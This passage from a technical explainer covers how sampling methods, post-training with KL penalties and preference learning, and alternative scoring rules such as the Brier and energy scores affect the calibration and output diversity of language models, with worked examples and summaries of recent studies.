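where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. They choose the power a that gives the best average logarithmic score on human text. The new score of a text is a ln p(text) − ln Z. At the best a, a small change in a makes no difference to the average, which requires the average of ln p(text) to be the same over human texts as over the new model's texts. The new model's log loss and entropy are then equal. Its log loss also can't be worse than before, because a = 1 would have left the model unchanged. But Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it.

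Ordinary temperature is easy to compute because it rescales one token at a time, but it ignores what each token leads to. Cao and colleagues approximate the whole-text version by making a token's new probability proportional to

p(token)^(1 + b) × e^(−bH),

where b sets the strength of the correction and H is the entropy of everything the model would write after that token. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but H is 1 after one and 5 after the other, which tends to lead to nonsense. Ordinary temperature leaves them equal. With b = 0.5, the new rule gives them 0.88 and 0.12.

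Cao and colleagues prove that this rule can bring entropy close to the log loss without raising the log loss, provided that other models can learn to predict H accurately. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 positions and 50,000 tokens. They call the procedure impractical and did not test it, so the result shows only that losing diversity is avoidable in principle.

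### Order and shape

Truncation works well only if the model ranks good tokens above bad ones. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a model order calibrated if every token that can still lead to a valid reply is at least as probable as every token that can't. It calls a model shape calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid replies that continue from it, which makes all valid replies equally likely.

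Terms such as "shape-calibrated" are not directly related to the usual meaning of calibration. If diagnoses A, B and C all counted as valid, a shape-calibrated model would give each a probability of 1/3, which would be wrong for these patients. Equal probabilities make sense for a request such as "name a random US state", where no valid answer is better than another.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models. To test whether valid tokens rank above invalid ones, they forced a model to continue with each of many candidate tokens, completed the reply by greedy decoding, and asked another language model whether the result was valid. For a story that began with "In", the token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story", and the token ranked 507th produced a good sentence beginning with "Inebriated". Because the bad token ranked higher, any cutoff that keeps the good token also keeps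 the bad one.

Even the best cutoffs excluded valid tokens or included invalid ones, and this trade-off worsened from the first token tested to the third. Larger models did slightly better overall. But when 80% of the kept tokens had to be valid, the cutoffs still excluded most of the valid continuations for these models, and the results did not improve steadily with size.

These losses multiply over a long text. Suppose that at each of 50 steps, a cutoff can keep the rate of invalid tokens below 1% only by discarding a tenth of the valid continuations. If 90% of the finished texts must be valid, the rate can reach 1% at most ten steps. The cutoff must discard a tenth of the valid continuations at each of the other 40, so sampling can produce at most 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of the valid texts.

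This argument probably overstates the problem for real samplers. It assumes the sampler picks uniformly among the tokens it keeps, whereas a real sampler would very rarely pick the token ranked 208th. The judging model agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, so some of the apparent disorder may come from judging errors.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the shape of models' output distributions using tasks with a known list of valid answers, such as random digits and US states. The models put most of their probability on a few of the valid answers. Raising the temperature spread the probability out, but much of it went to invalid tokens.

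Suppose three valid tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.01, one invalid token has 0.02, and 3,000 other invalid tokens share the remaining 0.03. Sampling at a temperature of 2 reduces the chance of a valid token from 95% to 11%, because it takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, which raises small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. Keeping only the top two tokens removes all the invalid ones but also loses the third valid token, while keeping the top four includes that token along with the invalid one ranked above it.

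No cutoff can repair both faults. It can't remove a bad token without also removing every good token ranked below it, and it leaves the ratios among the kept tokens unchanged. Temperature changes the ratios but never the order. Combining a cutoff with temperature can work if the order is already right and the correct place to cut is known. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a cutoff set using the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and diversity on the US states. Even this cutoff fell short when the task was to generate random numbers with a limit on their sum.

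Making replies more varied still requires information beyond the model's probabilities. Banayeeanzade and colleagues sampled the first two tokens only from those judged valid. The average difference in meaning between replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting. The gain is modest given standard deviations of about 0.15.

### The altered distribution is a different forecast

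Evidence that a model is calibrated applies only to the distribution that was tested. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with one token. At a temperature of 1, it gives the more likely answer a probability of 0.7, and that answer is right 70% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gives the same answer in 84% of samples, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time. Confidence estimated by counting those samples would be too high by 14 percentage points. Lowering the temperature could help the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfident after step-by-step reasoning, but only a test at the new temperature would show whether it does.

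Lowering the temperature can even change which answer is most probable. In the previous section's example, answer A had six wordings with a probability of 0.1 each, and B had two with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.15. If each wording is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 reduces A's total probability from 0.60 to 0.41 and raises B's from 0.40 to 0.59.

Truncated distributions are harder to assess, because the logarithmic score breaks down when a text has zero probability. If 3% of the tokens in human text fall outside the nucleus, only about one human text in 440 has a nonzero probability at a length of 200 tokens. Holtzman and colleagues had this problem with a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. Top-k and nucleus sampling scored nearly zero, although people preferred their texts. To get usable scores, they generated the texts from a mixture with a 10% weight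 on the original distribution. The mixture with nucleus sampling scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for plain sampling, but people normally use nucleus sampling without this mixing.

The Brier score and a comparison of answer frequencies with outcomes both stay finite, so they still work for short answers, but neither can restore the probabilities that truncation removes. Someone who knows the temperature T can undo its effect by raising the altered probabilities to the power T and rescaling, but they can't work out the original value from a probability of zero. With k = 2, a doctor could draw a thousand samples for the same patient and never see diagnosis C, which one patient in five has.

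## How does post-training change the spread of a model's answers?

Post-training, which often uses reinforcement learning, changes the probabilities that a model computes. Temperature and truncation only adjust those probabilities while the model generates text, so a developer can turn them off.

### A correctness reward favours certainty

A correctness reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As shown in the section on scoring rules, its average is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer, because the expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities. For the patients whose symptoms fit diseases A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, moving one percentage point of the model's probability from B to A adds 0.002 to the expected reward, whether the model currently names A 50% or 98% of the time. The expected reward therefore keeps rising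 until the model names A every time.

A simplified model of training shows how alternatives disappear if each answer's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. When A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities rises by 0.2 per unit of time, so a ratio of 5 to 3 becomes about 90 to 1 after 20 units. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes such collapse, and that too little exploration or too weak a penalty does not fully explain it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) notes that maximizing even a reward that perfectly captured human preferences would leave only the single best text.

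### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective becomes

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the starting probability of answer i, rᵢ is its expected reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To find the best p, let

p*ᵢ = aᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for rᵢ and substituting the result turns the objective into

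β ln Z − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p*ᵢ).

Only the last sum depends on p. It is another KL divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. The optimum is therefore p*, the starting distribution times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1.

The table applies this formula to a model that starts with the true probabilities.

| β | Probabilities for A, B, C | Accuracy of a random draw | Expected logarithmic score |
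|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.38 | −1.03 |
| 1 | 0.559, 0.275, 0.166 | 0.40 | −1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.908, 0.074, 0.018 | 0.48 | −1.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.988, 0.011, 0.001 | 0.50 | −2.75 |

The model was perfectly calibrated before training and is overconfident afterwards, because the frequency of each disease counts twice, once in the starting distribution and once in the reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.001 as another common value. If β is 0.001 and two answers start out equally probable but their rewards differ by 0.1, the answer with the higher reward is about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other at the optimum.

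*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because every answer with a positive starting probability keeps a positive probability. The probability does stay positive, but it can become so small, such as 10⁻⁴³, that the answer will practically never be sampled.

Some developers reverse the penalty, using β Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/pᵢ), hoping to preserve more alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal probabilities are then βaᵢ ÷ (Λ − rᵢ), where Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three diseases at β = 0.1, that gives 0.83, 0.12 and 0.06, which is less extreme than before but still badly overconfident. They conclude that the penalty's direction matters less than its strength, the rewards and the starting probabilities.

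A weak penalty is useful because it lets a rare but better answer overtake a common one. In one of their simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of 1.7%, while a better one has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.26%. The two are equally probable at β = 0.13. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.05 makes the better answer 22 times as probable as the common one.

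### When several answers are right

Only one of the three diagnoses can be correct, but a theorem may have many valid proofs, and a program that checks them will give each a reward of 1. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that reward alone then neither encourages nor discourages variety. A model that always produces one valid proof gets the same score as a model that spreads its probability across a thousand of them.

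The penalty breaks this tie. All the right answers have the same exp(r/β), so the optimum keeps the ratios between their starting probabilities, and the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero as β does. The limit is the starting model restricted to right answers, which would be an excellent result for many purposes.

Actual training can narrow the spread much more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. The formula explains why 2 never becomes as likely as 1, but it explains why 2 disappears only if 2 was very rare to begin with.

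One reason, Dymetman suggests, is that a real model usually can't match the ideal distribution exactly. Training must then settle for an approximation, and with a small β the training objective gives far more weight to the share of right answers than to their variety. In his example, a model starts with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 on three right answers and 0.25 on each of two wrong ones. Restricting it to the right answers would give 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One approximation nearly keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% on the third answer and 5% on each of the other two. When β is below about 0.064, the second approximation scores better on the objective.

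### Training on people's preferences

Chat models also learn from people's choices between pairs of replies. In the standard method, developers fit a reward r so that the predicted share of raters who prefer reply y to reply y′ is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r′ − r)). They then maximize the fitted reward with the usual penalty. If a share s of raters prefers y, the difference in reward is ln(s/(1 − s)), and the formula for the optimum gives

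odds of y over y′ = starting odds × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β).

Slocum and colleagues derive this result and show that it also holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. If 80% of raters prefer y and the model starts with even odds, training with a β of 0.1 turns the raters' odds of 4 to 1 into model odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Even a 51% majority would give y a probability of 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

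With β = 1 and even starting odds, the model would choose y 80% of the time, matching the raters. But 80% of raters can prefer a wrong reply, so this match isn't calibration in the sense used so far. Preserving disagreement isn't always desirable either. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in a dataset they use, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise, in which case following the majority makes sense.

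### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A correctness reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Any guess that might be right, even a guess at a stranger's birthday, therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this argument about the tests that developers use to compare models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

The penalty for leaving the starting model slows this process but doesn't reverse it. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 60% of a set of hard questions and otherwise guesses, with a 10% chance of being right. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, so the model guesses 83% of the time. At β = 0.01, it almost never declines to answer.

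If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

A fixed deduction for wrong answers would stop the model from asserting diagnosis A for patients who have only a 50% chance of having A. But the model would say "I don't know" to every one of them, which wouldn't help the doctor decide whether to test for C. The deduction only teaches the model whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. A later section covers rewards that include a proper scoring rule, which scores the probability the model states.

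### Where models lose their variety

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included a plot that became the standard illustration of the problem. On a set of exam questions, the base model was close to perfectly calibrated and the post-trained model was clearly worse. The plot is now mainly of historical interest, and it compares the model only before and after post-training, so it can't show which stage made calibration worse.

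Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how diversity changed at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a copy of the model after each step. They sampled 16 replies per prompt from 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included mathematics, programming, summaries and stories. They measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between replies to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

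| Version | Training on example replies | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of spread came from training on example replies, which maximizes the logarithmic score. This is consistent with the theory of proper scores, because such training reproduces the distribution of the examples, and here the examples were narrow. Two other models had written all of the Think version's 2.3 million reasoning examples. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less spread at this stage, but it started from the already narrowed Think model, so the two versions are not independent tests.

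RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept almost all its diversity without any KL penalty. The formulas above describe the optimum, and real training may stop long before reaching it. But RL-Zero was less accurate than Think. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

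A model can lose diversity without losing calibration, for example if it used to give many different wrong answers and now gives the right one every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct replies only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, compared with between 57% and 64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements.

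Some of the remaining loss of spread makes majority voting less useful. Taking a majority vote over 16 replies improved the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24%, but Think's by only 0.4%, because Think's replies were nearly all the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

Changing the prompt doesn't reliably bring the alternatives back. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks but left diversity almost unchanged. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. As training continued, the models chose that side more often by default and became worse at giving the other side when told to.

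In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Training it only to recognize the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved its default view. The main training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows what such training can do but provides little evidence of how far this has happened in commercial models.

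### Some models are too varied

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the variety of a model's answers with that of the people it is supposed to imitate. The collision probability, Σ pⱼ², is the chance that two independent answers are the same. It is 0.38 for the true distribution over diseases A, B and C and 0.83 for the penalized optimum at β = 0.1, so the trained model repeats itself 2.2 times as often as it should. A model that gives each disease a probability of 1/3 repeats itself 0.88 times as often as it should, so its answers are too varied.

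They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a question. Three models gave too narrow a range of answers, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth model's ratio was close to 1. For programming problems, where they measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Solutions from both Qwen models varied more than those from human programmers, while solutions from both Gemma models varied less.

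The programming comparison may exaggerate how often models are too varied. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, whereas a model's program only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from programs that are wrong in different ways.

Further training on real human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Training on fewer answers could make the match worse. For the model that started near 1, the ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. That divergence is the model's shortfall in expected logarithmic score,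 so a shortfall of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1.

However, a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the probabilities are right. A model that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would have the right collision probability even though it ranked the diseases in reverse order.

### Making good answers equally likely

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO objective but changes the pairs of replies used for training. Ordinary DPO typically contrasts the reply with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. The new method samples many replies, selects a high-reward group and a low-reward group, and contrasts the most unusual reply in the first group with the most typical reply in the second. A reply may count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability or because it contains rare words.

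The test asked models for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The new method increased the variety of these attributes by up to 30% over the starting model and 46% over ordinary DPO, with comparable or better quality.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. They pick a common good answer z as a reference point and give every other good answer y the reward

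r(z) + β ln(a_z/a_y).

A rarer answer gets a larger bonus, which exactly cancels its lower starting probability, so a_y exp(reward/β) equals a_z exp(r(z)/β) for every y. At the optimum, all answers above a chosen quality threshold are therefore equally probable. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs learned to produce both almost equally often.

As with shape calibration in the previous section, equal probabilities suit random names but not diagnoses. Dierking and colleagues give developers more control by letting them specify how often each view should appear, then maximizing reward under that constraint. But someone has to supply the right frequencies, and for medical diagnoses those are what the model was supposed to estimate.

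### Separate weights for variety and familiarity

The penalty contains two different incentives. Slocum and colleagues separate them using the identity

−Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/aᵢ) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln aᵢ.

The first term on the right is the entropy, which rewards variety. The second rewards answers that the starting model considered probable. Giving them separate weights, α for entropy and β for familiarity, changes the optimum to

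pᵢ ∝ aᵢ^(β/α) exp(rᵢ/α).

Suppose 80% of raters prefer y, but the starting model favours y′ by 9 to 1. With the ordinary penalty, β = 1 gives y a 31% probability, and β = 0.1 gives it more than 99.99%. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, y gets 76%, close to the raters' 80%.

Slocum and colleagues tested calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA by comparing the model's probabilities for the answer letters with the correct answers. DPO worsened the calibration of a Mistral-7B model already trained on example conversations. Raising α relative to β made calibration better than before preference training, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

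For one-letter answers, though, the new optimum is the DPO optimum at a higher temperature, so adjusting the temperature after training might work as well. Separate weights have a clearer advantage for longer text, where raising the temperature token by token soon produces nonsense. On hard GSM8K problems with 128 attempts each, the method solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a raised temperature. Ordinary DPO was best on the easy and medium problems.

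### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach trains a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of maximizing reward. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) do this, and FlowRL (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning for language models. If the expected rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model produces them with exactly those probabilities and is calibrated. This result depends on how the reward is defined, since a model that samples in proportion to exp(reward/0.1) would give A a probability of 0.84.

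*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy called inverse probability scaling. In its simplest form, this divides an answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that a rare success counts for more. Suppose a patient has disease y. The model samples y with probability p_y and then gets a reward of 1/p_y, and every other answer gets nothing. The average training step is

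p_y × (1/p_y) × ∇ ln p_y = ∇ ln p_y,

where ∇ ln p_y is the change in the model's parameters that raises ln p_y fastest. This is the same step that maximum-likelihood training would take on that patient. When each case has one right answer, the corrected reward is therefore the logarithmic score in another form, and it is best to report the true probabilities.

The equivalence fails when several answers can be right at once. Suppose a blood count and a urinalysis each have a 90% chance of being appropriate for a patient. Proportional sampling gives each test a probability of 0.5, because the two probabilities must add up to one. It would also give each test 0.5 if each had only a 10% chance of being appropriate.

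## What happens when text models are trained on a different scoring rule?

Researchers have trained text models on the Brier, spherical and energy scores, which all have their best expected value when a model reports the true probabilities. In practice, these models differ from those trained on the logarithmic score. Most of the experiments measured the quality of the generated text, which can improve while the probabilities get worse.

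### Scoring one token at a time

Because nobody can compute the Brier or spherical score of a whole text, Shao and colleagues score each next-token distribution separately and add up the results:

score of a text = Σ S(p(· | earlier tokens), next token).

The best model under this objective still matches q, the true distribution of texts. During training, the earlier tokens come from real text, so the next token follows q's conditional distribution given those tokens. Because S is strictly proper, the expected score in each context is highest when the model assigns exactly those probabilities. A model that does this in every context that occurs has the best total expected score, and the product of its token probabilities is q(text).

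Suppose 60% of texts name San Francisco and 40% name New York. The best first-word probabilities are 0.6 for "San" and 0.4 for "New". The best probability is then 1 for "Francisco" after "San" and 1 for "York" after "New". Multiplying the word probabilities gives 0.6 for "San Francisco", 0.4 for "New York", and 0 for "San York". With the logarithmic score, the token scores add up to the score of the whole text. Adding up Brier or spherical token scores gives a different rule from scoring the whole text at once, but both rules have the same optimum.

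### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

Shao and colleagues first trained models from scratch to translate English into German and French and to summarize news articles. On all three datasets, models trained with the logarithmic score learned fastest and performed best, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. The learning rates and other settings came from earlier work with the logarithmic score, which may have given that score an advantage.

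The other two scores did better when used in a second stage of training. Shao and colleagues switched the scoring rule for partly trained translation and summarization models, keeping the total number of training steps the same. They also used each rule to train the 2023 base models LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on 52,000 instruction-following examples. The table gives BLEU for translation and ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, for summarization. Higher is better for both.

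| Model and task | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, English to German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Larger model, English to French | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| Small model, summaries | 39.7 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, average of four translation directions | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, average of four translation directions | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, summaries | 28.7 | 32.2 | 30.9 |

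The gains were small for the specialized models and larger for LLaMA, especially the 7-billion-parameter model. In a test of multi-turn conversation, the models trained with the Brier and spherical scores did better overall, particularly at reasoning and extracting information. Those trained with the logarithmic score did better at writing, role-play and technical questions.

Strict propriety probably doesn't explain these gains. Shao and colleagues also tested an improper rule designed to make the model's distribution sharper than the data's. Training with it gave a score of 40.15 on summaries, almost the same as the 40.20 from training with the Brier and spherical scores.

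### Why rules with the same optimum produce different models

A network computes a number for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Training changes the logits in proportion to how steeply the score rises with them. If the right token has probability p, the slope with respect to its own logit is

- 1 − p for the logarithmic score
- 2p(1 − 2p + Σ pⱼ²) for the Brier reward
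- s(1 − s²) for the spherical score, where s is the score itself, p ÷ √(Σ pⱼ²).

The table gives these slopes for a model at the start of training, when all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, and for three cases in which one wrong token has all the remaining probability.

| Probability of the right token | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 (all tokens equal) | 1.00 | 0.00004 | 0.0045 |
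| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.012 |

The slopes in the first row have the same order as the results of training from scratch. This fits a suggestion by Shao and colleagues that the logarithmic score's larger early gradient helps models learn faster. Gradient size can't be the whole explanation, because common training algorithms rescale their updates, which offsets some of the difference in overall size.

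Even after rescaling, the two rules give tokens different relative weights. Under the logarithmic score, a token with probability 0.01 has about ten times as much influence as a token with probability 0.9. Under the Brier score, the two have nearly equal influence, and tokens with mid-range probabilities have the most. A Brier-trained model therefore learns little from a word to which it gave a very low probability, which limits the effect of typing errors but also makes rare names harder to learn.

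The same difference affects how quickly training corrects a wrong probability. For a yes/no event with true probability q, to which the model assigns probability p, the average slope is q − p under the logarithmic score and 4p(1 − p)(q − p) under the Brier score. Both are zero when p = q. But if a disease has a true probability of 0.10 and the model assigns it 0.01, the slope is 0.09 under the logarithmic score and 0.0036 under the Brier score. A model trained for a limited time with the Brier score may therefore keep an error that training with the logarithmic score would have removed.

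This could also explain why the Brier and spherical scores work better as a second stage of training. A model already trained on the logarithmic score has learned the rare words, and training with the new rule then concentrates on the choices between plausible tokens. Shao and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that changing the rule may help a model escape a region where training has stalled.

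### Score smoothing

Developers often train a model towards a slightly blurred version of the data, to discourage overconfidence. This method, label smoothing, replaces the true probability qᵢ of each of m outcomes with

(1 − ε)qᵢ + ε/m.

With ε = 0.1, the patients whose symptoms fit diseases A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have target probabilities of 0.483, 0.303 and 0.213. Shao and colleagues extend the idea to any scoring rule by mixing the score of the observed outcome with the average score over all outcomes:

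smoothed score = (1 − ε) S(p, i) + (ε/m) Σ S(p, j).

Its expected value equals the ordinary expected score, calculated with the blurred probabilities instead of the true ones. A strictly proper rule therefore leads the model to report the blurred probabilities, which are slightly wrong by design.

The Brier and spherical scores give a model little incentive to blur its predictions. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, one is certain, and ε is 0.1. The blurred target gives the certain outcome 0.901 and every other outcome 0.001. The table compares the expected smoothed score of a model that predicts the original distribution with that of a model that predicts the blurred one.

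| Report | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the blurring | −∞ | 0.8020 | 0.9010 |
| Follows it | −0.7778 | 0.8119 | 0.9011 |

Shao and colleagues fix this by adding a logarithmic penalty for every outcome whose probability falls below ε/m. The penalty is zero at the blurred target, so it doesn't change the optimum.

The method was tested on translation from ten languages into English, with about 200,000 sentence pairs per language. A model trained with label smoothing and the logarithmic score averaged 33.9 BLEU. Further training lowered the average to 33.6 with the plain Brier score and to 33.8 with the smoothed version. Adding the logarithmic penalty raised it to 34.5. In this experiment, the Brier score improved on the logarithmic score only when the added penalty restored some of the logarithmic score's sensitivity to small probabilities.

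### Better text does not mean better probabilities

The translation and summarization results come from beam search, which returns a single output, so they can't show whether the model assigns the right probabilities to the alternatives.

Beam search also hides errors in the long tail of unlikely tokens. Because the Brier score squares errors, a model that spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary loses at most 0.0001 in expected Brier reward per token. Under the logarithmic score, it loses up to about 0.01. Training on the Brier score therefore does little to remove this tail, even though sampling from it can ruin a long text.

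When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the Brier or spherical score, both of these scores and BLEU improved on the English-to-German test set, but the logarithmic score fell significantly. The model must have given much lower probability to some of the words that human translators used. Shao and colleagues don't report expected calibration error or any other direct measure of calibration.

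That fall could come from a few rare words or from widespread overconfidence, and the scores alone can't show which. Shao and colleagues recommend judging language models on several scores together instead of relying on perplexity, which depends only on the logarithmic score.

### A language model without token probabilities

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up the logarithmic score for a different reason in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*. Their model, CALM, generates several tokens at once to save computation. A separate network first learns to compress four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and to recover the tokens from it with more than 99.9% accuracy. The language model then predicts the next vector instead of the next token.

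The model can't list a probability for every possible vector because there are infinitely many. Instead, it combines its summary of the earlier text with random noise and outputs one vector, and different noise gives a different vector. A program can sample from the resulting probability distribution but can't compute the likelihood of a given vector, so training uses the energy score, which rewards samples for being close to the real vector and for differing from one another. Each training step compares eight samples from the model with 100 slightly varied versions of the real vector.

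An experiment with the energy score's exponent shows how much strict propriety matters here. With exponents from 1 to 1.75, models reached between 4.3 and 4.7 on the paper's measure of quality. At an exponent of 2, where the score depends only on the average vector and is no longer strictly proper, the result was 0. The average of two sensible phrases' vectors need not stand for any sensible phrase. (Training also failed at 0.75, for which Shao and colleagues blame unstable gradients.)

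Other strictly proper scores are possible for vectors. Shao and colleagues point out in their earlier work on images that training diffusion models, which turn noise into data over many steps, maximizes the Hyvärinen score. This score depends on how steeply the log-probability changes around the observed outcome. A diffusion version of CALM did worse than the energy-score version and needed many steps, instead of one, to produce each vector.

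### Estimating a Brier score from samples

Perplexity is unavailable for CALM, so Shao and colleagues evaluate it with a Brier score that needs only samples. Let y be the real continuation and let x₁ and x₂ be two independent draws from the model. The estimate is

[x₁ = y] + [x₂ = y] − [x₁ = x₂],

where each bracket is 1 if the two items match and 0 otherwise. Each draw matches y with probability p(y), and the two draws match each other with probability Σ pⱼ², so the average is 2p(y) − Σ pⱼ², the Brier reward.

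Their metric, BrierLM, applies this estimate to the next token and to the next two, three and four tokens, treating each sequence as a single outcome. The score is the geometric mean of the four averages, multiplied by 100. In one experiment the averages were 21.81%, 6.88%, 2.59% and 1.25%, giving a BrierLM of 4.70. Exact matches of four tokens are rare, so a reliable estimate requires a lot of text.

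Shao and colleagues checked the metric by computing both BrierLM and the usual logarithmic loss for ordinary language models of several sizes at many points in training. The correlation was −0.966 and the rank correlation was −0.991, both negative because a higher BrierLM is better and a lower loss is better. This shows that BrierLM can replace perplexity for tracking how such models improve. But these models were all trained on the logarithmic score, and most reasonable measures improve together as a model learns. The correlation may not hold between models trained on different rules, since the Brier score rose while the logarithmic score fell in Shao and colleagues' earlier fine-tuning experiments.

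By this metric, CALM performs slightly worse than ordinary models that use more computation. A version with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, against 6.05 for an ordinary model with 281 million, but it used 44% less computation in training and 34% less when generating text. It needs less computation because it produces four tokens per step. When CALM produced one token per step, it used more computation than an ordinary model and performed worse.

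The two match rates that make up BrierLM could also serve as a rough check on calibration. If a model's distribution is the true one, two of its draws match each other as often as one draw matches the real text. For the three diseases, both rates are 38%. For the overconfident report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), two draws match each other 66% of the time, but a draw matches the patient's disease only 45% of the time. Like other checks based on averages, this one would miss errors that cancel out. Shao and colleagues measure both rates, but they use them to study temperature.

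Lowering the temperature normally requires the model's probabilities, but it can be done with samples alone. For a temperature of 0.5, a program draws two outputs and keeps the result only if they match. An output with probability p is then accepted with probability proportional to p², as a temperature of 0.5 requires. This exact method discards many draws at low temperatures, so Shao and colleagues also give a faster approximation.

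### Squared scoring for language flows

Another kind of model, a continuous language flow, starts with a random vector at every position in a text and gradually turns these into token vectors. At each step it computes a probability for every token at every position, then moves each position's vector towards the probability-weighted average of the token vectors.

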